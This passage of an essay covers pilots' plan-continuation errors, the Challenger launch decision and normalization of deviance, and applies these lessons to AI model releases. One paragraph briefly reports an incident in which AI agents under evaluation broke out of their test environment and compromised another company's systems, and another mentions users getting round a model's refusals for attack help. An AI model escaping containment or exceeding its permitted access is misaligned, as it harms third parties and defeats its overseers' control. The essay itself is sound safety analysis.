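Berman and Dismukes found a tendency to continue with the original plan in at least nine of the 19 accidents. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found "press-on-itis" in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed. Orasanu and colleagues cite McCoy and Mickunas, who found plan continuation errors in 62% of bad-weather accidents among private pilots and small commercial operators.

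These percentages don't measure the chance that carrying on will end in a crash. Suppose 1,000 crews meet a storm that may be unsafe to fly through. 900 carry on and three of them crash, while the other 100 divert and land safely. Every accident report will describe a crew that carried on, but 99.7% of the crews that carried on landed safely. The three reports alone aren't enough to work out that figure, because they leave out the other 897 flights.

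Reports of incidents that did not end in a crash help a little, because the pilots were not judging their decisions in the light of a disaster. Orasanu and colleagues cite a study of reports that pilots of private and small commercial flights had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of safety incidents. Among the reports about decisions in bad weather, 35% described plan continuation errors. In about two-thirds of those, the pilots said they should have done something differently. But pilots are more likely to report a flight that worried them, so the sample still leaves out most flights on which the pilot carried on and thought no more about it.

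Berman and Dismukes argue that almost any experienced pilot who knew only what the accident crews knew at each moment would be vulnerable to similar errors. They based this on analysing accidents, not on testing other pilots in the same position. If they are right, many crews that never crash should also be flying into dangerous weather.

### Storms near Dallas

Many pilots appear to fly through storms as they near their destination. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, combined weather radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving at two Dallas airports during 63 hours of storms on nine days in 1997. They counted 1,952 encounters between an aircraft and a storm. Pilots flew through the storm in 1,310 of these, about two-thirds, and went around it in the other 642.

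Many of those storms were weak. The National Weather Service grades rain intensity from 1 to 6, and air traffic controllers have a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid level 3 or above. Pilots encountered storms this heavy 908 times and flew through them 423 times (47%). This rate varied greatly with the circumstances.

| Encounters with heavy storms | Flew through |
|---|---|
| Within 25 km of the airport | 90% (266 of 297) |
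| More than 25 km away | 26% (157 of 611) |
| Another aircraft had used the route in the last 10 minutes | 56% (344 of 610) |
| No aircraft had used it in the last 10 minutes | 26% (79 of 298) |
| More than 25 km away, running over 15 minutes late | 39% (14 of 36) |
| More than 25 km away, not running that late | 18% (31 of 175) |

Far from the airport, a single measure of how much water a storm held accounted for 82% of the variation in whether pilots flew through it or around it. Within 25 km of the airport, no measure of the weather helped to predict what they would do, but so few pilots detoured there that there was little variation to explain.

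Rhoda and Pawlak did not interview any pilots, so their work does not establish that pilots stop caring about storms as they near the runway. They list several other things that change near an airport. Pilots have less room to turn aside without losing their place in the landing queue. They are busier, echoes from the ground clutter their radar, and they may be flying below the most intense part of the storm, which makes the storm harder to judge. They may also have better information, because they can hear the crews ahead of them on the radio, and many airports require controllers to pass on warnings of sudden changes in wind.

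Detours also add more distance near the airport. Aircraft that went around a storm there flew much further on average than those that went through it, while far from the airport they flew hardly any further. In the delay rule, this means that the cost of waiting, C, was higher near the airport. The chance that the warning was real, p, may also have seemed lower to a crew that had just heard others land safely. Some crews may therefore have been right to accept a storm at 10 km that they would have avoided at 60 km. The tracks alone don't show whether a crew took a reasonable gamble or made a biased decision.

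Rhoda and Pawlak tested another explanation, that crews fly through storms mainly because they are busy and their radar is poor. Crews that make sharp turns before landing are busier than those that fly straight in, and their radar picks up more of the ground, so they should have flown through storms more often. Instead, 85% of them flew through storms, compared with 88% of those flying straight in. The test is weak because only 16 of the encounters involved a straight approach.

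Followers may have flown through storms more often than leaders partly because of imitation, since a crew can reasonably take another's safe passage as evidence about the storm. But followers also met 36% of their heavy storms within 25 km of the airport, where nearly everyone flew through, compared with 17% for leaders. Excluding encounters near the airport, followers flew through about 34% of heavy storms and leaders about 23%, a much smaller gap than the 56% and 26% for all encounters. These figures are approximate because the published counts do not quite agree.

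Another problem is that leaders may have turned away more often because they met worse storms. If several crews refuse to fly through a violent storm, the route stays empty, and the next crew to meet the storm there is defined as a leader.

Pressure to make up time is an obvious explanation for the late aircraft, but late crews may also have had less fuel left and fewer clear routes to choose from. "Late" here meant that the flight itself had taken longer than scheduled, and bad weather is a common reason for that. The comparison also included only 36 late encounters.

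The night flights provide some evidence that pilots misjudged the weather. Lightning is easier to see in the dark, so Rhoda and Pawlak thought pilots might avoid more electrical storms at night. Instead, pilots avoided 60% of storms with frequent lightning by day and only 31% at night. They may rely on seeing the shape of a storm cloud, which darkness hides. The night storms may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The six airlines with enough heavy-storm encounters to compare did not differ significantly, so the pattern is probably not due to one company's reckless culture.

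### Experiments in flight simulators

In a simulator, researchers control when the weather changes, so crews cannot end up in worse storms because of their own earlier choices. Most of these experiments are about private flying under visual flight rules, which require pilots to stay in conditions where they can see where they are going. In cloud or poor visibility, a pilot flying by sight can lose control or hit the ground.

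Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, found that pilots on a simulated cross-country flight who met bad weather early flew further into it before diverting than those who met it late. This is the opposite of what sunk-cost theory predicts, which is that a pilot who has nearly finished a flight should be more reluctant to turn back than one who has just set off.

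The early group also gave more optimistic estimates of the weather. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore concluded that pilots fly into bad weather at least partly because they misjudge it, not only because they have put time and effort into the flight. Pilots with less flying experience also flew further into the bad weather, which fits this explanation because they have seen less worsening weather.

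The optimistic estimates do not establish why pilots continued, because a pilot who wants to carry on may persuade himself that the sky is clearing. The early group may also have been sensible to continue for a while, if a longer flight ahead gave the weather more time to improve. But neither possibility would make the findings fit the simple prediction that people persist more as they invest more.

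*The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time* (Saxton, 2008) added a financial incentive to the design. Forty pilots from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, aged about 21 on average, flew a simulated 42-minute trip to deliver a liver to a patient in Gainesville, Florida. The weather began to worsen after 12 minutes for half of them and after 30 minutes for the rest. Over two minutes, visibility fell from 10 miles to 3 and the cloud thickened. All the pilots received $25, and half could earn another $20 by reaching Gainesville. A staged radio failure stopped them from asking permission to continue on instruments. The table shows the average time they flew into the bad weather, which Saxton capped at 15 minutes.

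| | Bad weather early | Bad weather late |
|---|---|---|
| $20 bonus for arriving | 12.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| No bonus | 7.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

Pilots with a bonus continued longest if they met bad weather early and turned back soonest if they met it late, though Saxton had expected the late group to continue longest. Without a bonus, the timing made little difference. Part of the gap of nearly six minutes between the two bonus groups may come from the way Saxton measured time. On a 42-minute flight, a pilot who met the weather after 30 minutes and never turned back would land about 12 minutes later, whereas one who met it early could reach the 15-minute cap. That three-minute difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

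Saxton interprets the result as support for the idea that pilots misjudged the weather, but misjudgment alone would not explain why $20 mattered. The money may have made pilots read unclear weather more hopefully. Or they may have judged it correctly and continued for the money, which was sensible in a simulator, where they couldn't be hurt. With only ten pilots in each group, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

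Another simulator experiment does support sunk-cost theory. Thirty-six licensed pilots each made two flights, one along a coast in deteriorating weather and one over mountains as cloud built up beneath them. They broke visual flight rules in 42% of the flights. On the coastal route, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue. But as in Arkes and Blumer's aircraft experiment, those who had invested more were usually also closer to finishing.

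Saxton cites work by Burian, Orasanu and Hitt, who found more plan continuation errors when the weather worsened gradually than when it worsened quickly. This may be because many pilots fail to notice a gradual change, though a slow decline also gives pilots who do notice more chances to put off the decision. The least experienced quarter of pilots were also more likely to carry on than the most experienced quarter.

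In the Dallas flight tracks, airline crews flew through more storms near their destination, while Wiegmann's simulator pilots turned back sooner when bad weather came late. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A late encounter in Saxton's experiment still left nearly a third of the flight to go, whereas a crew 25 km from a Dallas runway was only minutes from landing. Airline crews also have radar, controllers and other aircraft to guide them. Being close to the destination may matter only at the very end of a flight, or it may matter less than other things that change as pilots get closer, such as how much a detour would add to the flight and how well they can see the storm.

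Together, the studies give stronger support to misreading than to sunk cost as an explanation. They also suggest that misreading and motivation are hard to separate, because people can more easily believe what suits them when the signs are unclear.

### What a release team can use

A release team may also face signs that change gradually. Suppose a company tests a new version of an AI model each week and compares it with the previous week's. The share of dangerous requests that the model fails to refuse rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, then to 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.2%. Each rise is small enough to dismiss as chance, but after four weeks the share has more than doubled. The team would see this sooner if it compared every version with the one it had when it set the launch date. Similarly, Orasanu and Martin recommend giving pilots displays that combine information and show trends.

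Warnings may also arrive separately, as they did for the crew of Flight 1420. One engineer might know about a failed security test, another about slow servers, and a third about complaints from early users. Each may be too busy fixing one problem to ask whether all three together are reason to stop the launch. A company could have someone with no other tasks to finish before the release combine the reports.

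The crew asked whether they could legally land, which assumed they would continue the approach. Similarly, a release meeting can spend an hour on whether engineers will fix a fault by Thursday without asking whether Thursday is still the right date. Berman and Dismukes advise crews to state the threat, its signs and their plan for handling it, then ask what would happen if their assumptions were wrong and whether they would find out in time. They want crews to do this early, before they are too busy to think it through. A release team could do it when it sets the date. The advice is sensible, but the article does not report testing it, even with pilots.

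Better information may not be enough if people use it to take more risk. Orasanu and Martin mention anecdotal evidence that pilots fly closer to the limits when they get new safety equipment. A company with a better monitoring system might likewise decide it can release a less finished product. That may be reasonable if the system catches faults in time, but then the company can't also count the system as an extra margin of safety.

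Pilots differ from the people who approve releases in several ways. A pilot who misjudges a storm may die in it, while the people who approve a release seldom suffer most of the harm. Orasanu and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Wagenaar and Keren that people often confuse those who took the risks with those who ran them. An aircraft's crew do both, so carelessness about other people's safety is unlikely to explain what they do.

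Companies also have less excuse than pilots for deciding in a hurry. An aircraft has limited fuel and cannot stop in mid-air, but a company can usually delay a release by another week while it investigates. Heavy workload and stress may still affect the engineers in the final days before a launch, but senior managers can schedule the decision outside those days.

On the other hand, pilots have some advantages over company managers. They make the same kind of landing many times, in weather that follows stable physical laws, and airlines have established procedures for diverting. A company releases far fewer products, and each may fail in a new way, so its managers have less experience to draw on when a test result looks odd. They may also have no routine for postponing a launch, which makes a delay seem like a crisis, whereas diverting is an ordinary part of a pilot's job.

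Pilots also have fewer options than software companies, because they cannot try a landing on a small scale first. When a warning is ambiguous, a software company can release to a few users before deciding on a full launch, provided that the fault would show up in a small trial and the harm would be limited to the people taking part.

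## When past successes are taken as proof of safety

A pilot who has often flown safely between storms may worry less about the next one. Organisations can grow used to a danger in the same way, even when engineers measure it and managers sign off on it at every step. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's shuttles had returned from all 24 previous flights when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

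President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes testimony from the people who argued about the launch the night before, and lists the condition of the booster seals after earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and coined the term "normalization of deviance" to explain it.

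### How damaged seals became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments (a field joint) against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which designed and built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so any burning was a departure from the design.

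The joint had worried some engineers before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 pressure test it opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

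Hot gas first burned an O-ring in a field joint on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. It eroded the rubber to a depth of 0.053 inches, but managers didn't report this at the senior review before the next flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that the joint had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

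Gas burned two more rings on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring missing 0.095 inches still held. NASA cleared the next flight on this basis and accepted that some erosion might occur. The difference of 0.005 inches became the safety margin, though the original design had allowed for no erosion. Headquarters asked for a review of the joints but did not receive the final response until August 1985, and the shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

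In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch so far. Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring. That April, gas eroded the second ring in a nozzle joint. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with the problem unresolved. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's final launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

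At each step someone measured the damage and gave a reason for accepting it, but the standard moved from no damage, to damage within a calculated limit, to damage that reached the backup ring. The classification of the damage also changed. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, testified that the booster managers did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly. They therefore never entered it in the system that would have brought it to his office. NASA similarly reclassified foam strikes before it lost Columbia.

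### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, who held a teleconference that evening with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly explained that the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second, before the joint opened, and that cold would slow them. He later compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F.

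The NASA managers challenged Boisjoly's reasoning. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F (24°C). When they asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy recalled arguing that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules, and that the new rule might ground the shuttle until April.

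Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about 30. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again, but both gave up when they saw they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. They argued that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

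At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that its data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy and his superior telephoned Aldrich later that night about bad weather for the booster recovery ships but did not mention the argument over the seals.

Lund told the commission that he had changed his mind because the burden of proof was reversed. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal. He could not have met the new standard even with perfect foresight. When Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong because five of them held, Boisjoly agreed. The new burden of proof could have changed Thiokol's position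 without changing any engineer's opinion, although some writers attribute the change to groupthink.

Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider and said he had only questioned whether the data supported a limit of 53°F. NASA officials testified that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had a point, because 53°F was only the coldest temperature that NASA had tried in flight, and nobody had shown that the seals would fail below it. But weak data are a reason to launch only if opponents of the launch have to prove that it is unsafe, rather than supporters having to prove that it is safe.

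### The flights nobody compared

Much of the argument about temperature was based on two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Damage at both temperatures made cold look like a poor explanation. Field joints were damaged or marked by heat on seven flights in all, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and even these seven show no clear trend. A clear trend appears only when the undamaged flights are included. The counts below come from the Rogers Commission's published flight-by-flight list. They cover 23 flights because the boosters from one other flight sank at sea.

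| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F (19°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be 1 in 253. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line of 66°F comes from the same data. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach statistics students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

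The link between cold and joint damage remains after accounting for a change in how the joints were tested. Technicians tested each joint by blowing air between its two rings. In early 1984 NASA raised the pressure of this test, which may have blown holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Damage became more common afterwards, and all four cold flights came after the change, so the higher pressure could therefore explain their damage. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold flights had field-joint damage, compared with 2 of the other 11. If temperature didn't matter, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six with damage is 1 in 91.

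Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They applied logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with a measurement, to the 23 flights before the accident. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at launch, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. Their range of plausible values for the risk at 31°F had a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

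These estimates are less certain than they look. The launch was 22°F colder than any earlier one, so they depend on extending a curve well beyond the data, and a different curve that fitted the same flights could give a very different risk. The statisticians also knew in 1989 to study temperature. The engineers had suspected in 1986 that it mattered, but they had one evening to make the case.

If the estimates are roughly right, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. With seven people on board, this would have saved an average of about 0.8 lives and 11% of the value of a shuttle. Under the delay rule, NASA should have waited unless the delay would have cost more than that. In the first of the evening's two calls, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy's fear of waiting until April was about a permanent 53°F limit, which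 could have grounded the shuttle for much of the winter. He could have accepted a short delay without accepting that limit.

By the same estimates, Challenger had up to an 87% chance of avoiding this kind of failure. If it had, NASA would have had 25 successes and a new record for the coldest launch, and the engineers would have found it harder to object to a launch at 35°F.

### What 24 safe flights could show

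If each flight has the same chance q of ending in disaster, and nothing else is known, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − q)²⁴.

| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

Statisticians often treat a level of risk as compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, if it would produce a result like the one observed at least 5% of the time. By this standard, 24 safe flights alone could not rule out a risk of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per flight, though the actual risk may have been lower.

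Before the accident, NASA's management claimed that the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000. Flight experience alone could support that figure only after about 300,000 flights without a loss. Engineers can justify an estimate lower than 12% by testing parts and analysing how they fail, but NASA resisted putting numbers on such analyses. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

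The calculation assumes that the flights were alike and that one flight's outcome did not affect another's. The first assumption did not hold for a launch on such a cold morning. Only four of the flights with recovered boosters had launched below 66°F, and four safe flights are compatible with a risk of up to 53%. None of the 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited in the dispute over the cold had launched below 53°F, so the record alone put no limit on the risk at 31°F.

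The calculation also counts only disasters, which leaves out the evidence from the damaged rings. A ring that burns but holds can be evidence of a safety margin or a warning that the next one may fail. A real margin should be predictable, and this one was not. Thiokol had attributed the early damage to holes in the putty and calculated how deep the gas could burn, but by 1985 gas was getting past the first ring.

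### Sincere belief or a knowing trade

Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe, because they had learned over years of approvals to see burned O-rings as normal. She rejected the view that they were what sociologists call "amoral calculators", who knowingly endangered the crew to protect the schedule.

Several facts support the idea that managers knowingly traded safety for other goals. Mulloy complained about the schedule, and NASA had already called off a launch that day because of high winds. Two officials linked the 1983 waiver to the need to let the next flight go ahead, though the man who signed it denied any connection. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The original booster contract was worth an estimated $800m. The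 commission also criticised managers at Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

Vaughan's account fits the earlier years better. Marshall's managers did not hide the erosion of February 1984 from headquarters, which accepted it in a formal review. According to the commission, letters and memos from the time show that the managers believed there was plenty of margin. These documents are better evidence than the managers' testimony, because after the accident they had good reason to present themselves as sincere. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) quotes one of the managers as later saying that NASA had come to expect erosion and so no longer treated it as something to resolve before the next flight.

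The habit extended beyond the O-rings. A National Academies committee that audited NASA's reviews found that staff used the written reasons for keeping a dangerous part to justify accepting its design "as is", and made little effort to remove the danger.

Amoral calculation is also a poor explanation of the launch because the gamble was bad for the managers themselves. Someone who believed there was a 13% chance of destroying a shuttle on live television would hardly have launched just to avoid a short delay. The managers more likely thought the risk was tiny.

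But habit explains only part of the decision on the last evening. The engineers who knew the seals best had just told the managers that the next flight would go beyond anything they had tried. To approve the launch, Thiokol's managers had to set aside a recommendation their own company had made hours earlier. Wanting to satisfy NASA may have made them more willing to believe a weak argument, without making them think they were risking lives for a contract. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, but he may not have been able to judge their effect.

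### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and chemical plants. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers, and reviewed the 33 that met their criteria. They excluded papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters.

Many of the examples are small shortcuts. Some clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from an anaesthetic, to free the operating room sooner. Some train drivers pass so many caution signals that they no longer treat them as warnings. The review describes a cycle in which pressure to produce encourages a shortcut, nothing goes wrong, people come to see the risk as smaller, and the shortcut becomes the starting point for the next one. New safety equipment can speed up this cycle, as it may with pilots.

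The evidence behind this cycle is thin. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data such as accident reports and seven were case studies, which leaves five or six others (the published counts are slightly inconsistent). Sedlar and colleagues had a single researcher do the coding and used no tool to assess the papers' quality, reasoning that such tools don't suit conceptual work. They describe their model as "preliminary and untested" and call for experiments.

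The review also included only papers that discussed normalization of deviance or of risk, so the idea unsurprisingly turned up in every industry. The review therefore doesn't show how often organisations drift in this way, or how often the drift ends in an accident. One paper in the review reports that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely cause serious safety problems.

Some departures from a rule are sensible because the rule is bad. The review mentions that hospital staff wash their hands less often when the hand-washing stations are inconveniently placed. Skipping the washing is dangerous, but it also shows that the hospital should move the stations. Similarly, a strict limit may turn out to be unnecessary, and relaxing it after a proper test is learning, which is what NASA thought it was doing with the O-rings.

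The review also cites a study by Dillon and colleagues, who counted the anomalies that NASA reported on its shuttle missions. The number fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The researchers think NASA had probably come to accept the anomalies instead of fixing them. The number would also fall if engineers had solved the problems, so telling the two explanations apart requires checking what happened to each anomaly.

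### Are AI companies drifting?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same conditions NASA did. It draws on the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. It identifies four mechanisms, but the evidence that they operate in AI companies is stronger for some than for others.

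In AI, production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues claim that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution must now make their case. For this they mostly cite general arguments about AI races, not records of particular release decisions. The pressure is plausible, but nobody has shown its effect on the burden of proof in the way that Lund's testimony did for NASA.

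Organisations can draw false assurance from past success by treating a lack of disasters as evidence of safety. In AI, when a company releases a model that passed its tests and nothing terrible happens, both the model and the tests look sound. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that a danger can appear before release, where a clean record of public use would not reveal it, but it does not show that OpenAI had grown used to such escapes.

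Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way the division of labour can keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. Aldrich's ignorance of the O-ring problem is an example. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned from AI companies and said publicly that their employers put products first. Their accounts are useful because they saw the companies from inside, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

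The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed. This is certainly a weakness, but "erosion" may be the wrong word, because the paper describes outside oversight of AI as embryonic.

Comparing AI companies with Thiokol is difficult more generally because they have few settled standards. Thiokol's design allowed no burning of the O-rings, so investigators could measure each departure from it. With an AI model, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a fault. AI companies' published safety policies are the nearest equivalent to Thiokol's design, but the companies can rewrite them.

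Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because the records were so complete, and they say that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also admit that the resignations, the rewritten policies and the gap between test results and real-world safety are all "consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

A proposed test, not yet carried out, would distinguish companies that are learning from those that are normalizing deviance. Researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety policies and code whether each revision made them stricter or looser. They would then compare the dates of the revisions with those of new safety findings and of competitive events such as rivals' launches. Revisions should follow the findings if the company is learning, and the competitive events if it is normalizing deviance.

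The test would be easy to run because the policies are public, but its results could be hard to interpret. Suppose a company's researchers find in May that a limit is flagging harmless models, a rival releases a stronger product two weeks later, and the company loosens the limit in June. Either event could explain the change. AI companies publish results and release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after an event of each kind. Looser wording can also be justified, since good evidence can show that a rule was too strict.

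Researchers could strengthen the test by fixing both lists before they read the revisions, and by having people who don't know the dates do the coding. They could also check whether the finding a company cites would have justified the change if no rival had launched. Another check is whether the company's rules only loosen over several years, because a company that is learning should sometimes tighten them in response to an inconvenient finding. At NASA, the accepted limit for O-ring damage only loosened. Even with these changes, the test would cover only what companies write, and a company may apply an unchanged policy less strictly.

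### What one release shows about the next model

A release that goes smoothly is good evidence against frequent faults. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model and the company finds no cases of a particular harmful response, though it would have noticed any that occurred. At 95% confidence, the response occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10 million conversations. That still allows for up to about 300 cases in the next billion conversations, if people keep using the model in the same way.

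Past successes are only weak evidence that a release won't cause a rare, all-or-nothing disaster. Suppose a company thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be sound, with a 1% chance of disaster per release, or flawed, with a 10% chance. After one safe release, it should put the probability that they are sound at 52%. After ten in a row, it should put it at 72%, though its managers would probably feel far more confident than that.

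Even these modest gains depend on the next model being like the last. A more capable model takes the company outside its experience, as launching Challenger at 31°F did for NASA. An earlier model may have caused no harm because its safeguards worked, or because it could not do anything very dangerous. Suppose a model refuses most requests for help with a cyberattack, but some users get round the refusals. If the model writes poor attack code, nobody suffers and the release looks safe. A successor with the same safeguards and much better code could do serious damage, and the company would have had no warning from the earlier release unless it had counted how often users got round the refusals.

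Some experience from past releases does carry over to new ones. A company may have learned how quickly it can spot misuse, whether it can withdraw a model in time and which kinds of users cause trouble. These lessons hold if the new model works in much the same way and its misuse is no harder to detect.

Companies can also learn more from near misses than from the absence of disasters. They could record each time a model answers a request it should have refused or tries to get round its restrictions, then compare the rates across all earlier models, including those that caused no trouble. This would let them check before launch whether the rates rise with capability, a trend like the one hidden in the O-ring data.

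## How review meetings lose or use objections

Counting near misses helps only if the counts reach the people who approve a release. An objection can be lost at several points before then. The engineer who sees a problem may not raise it, a manager may not pass it on, or someone may leave it out of the summary for the final meeting. Even if it is in the summary, the people at the meeting may not discuss it or may give it too little weight.

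At NASA, objections could disappear without anyone hiding them. The agency reviewed each shuttle launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued all day. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) looks back on the research for her book about Challenger and describes how, by the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data or the doubts.

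Vaughan also thinks that strong words lost their force at NASA. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who later opposed the launch, warned in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The Rogers Commission read this as an alarm. But "catastrophe" was also an official NASA category for the effect of a part's failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts fell into the same category as the boosters. Staff who were really worried talked to each other about having "a bad day". This explains how a manager could have skimmed past the word "catastrophe", but not past the whole memo. Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which nobody would take for a routine classification.

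### Janis's model of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed groupthink in 1971 to explain failures in the final meeting. He studied American foreign-policy decisions that had ended badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that he thought the government had handled well, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that in the failures, members of a close group wanted agreement so much that they stopped judging the alternatives realistically.

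In the model, certain conditions make people seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms, and these lead to seven defects in the decision. The table follows the account of the model in *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993).

| Stage | What Janis expected to find |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group. Groupthink becomes likelier if the group is isolated, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no methodical procedure, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to the danger, whether from an outside threat, recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma. |
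| Symptoms | Members feel invulnerable, assume that the group is morally right, explain warnings away and stereotype outsiders. They keep doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees, put pressure on anyone who doesn't, and shield the group from unwelcome information. |
| Defects | The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives. It doesn't re-examine its preferred choice or the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours whatever supports its choice, and makes no plan for failure. |

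Janis regarded closeness as necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He also insisted in 1989 that analysts should diagnose groupthink only when nearly all the symptoms were present, along with the conditions and the defects. By this standard, the fact that everyone in a release meeting defers to the boss is not enough to show groupthink.

### What the tests support

Early evidence for Janis's groupthink model came almost entirely from case studies of fiascos. By the time Esser reviewed the research in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), psychologists had also carried out 11 laboratory studies. These gave little support to the role of group closeness, the condition Janis considered essential.

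Researchers created close groups by, for example, putting friends together or telling strangers that they would get on well. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, students played school administrators dealing with a personnel problem. Groups of friends decided no differently from groups of strangers. Some other studies found the opposite of what Janis predicted. Leana found in 1985 that members of less cohesive groups kept more information to themselves, and two later studies also found less self-censorship in close groups. People may find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know well. Mullen and colleagues combined nine experiments in 1994 and found no overall relationship between closeness and the quality of decisions, although closeness based on personal liking may do harm in large groups.

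The evidence on leaders is more consistent. Leana asked groups of students to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. When leaders promoted their own answer, groups proposed and discussed fewer options and tended to accept what the leader wanted. Yet members of these groups privately agreed with that answer less than members of other groups did. A manager who announces a preference early may therefore get a unanimous vote for it from people who don't agree with it. Flowers and two other research teams also found that groups with domineering leaders raised fewer facts in discussion.

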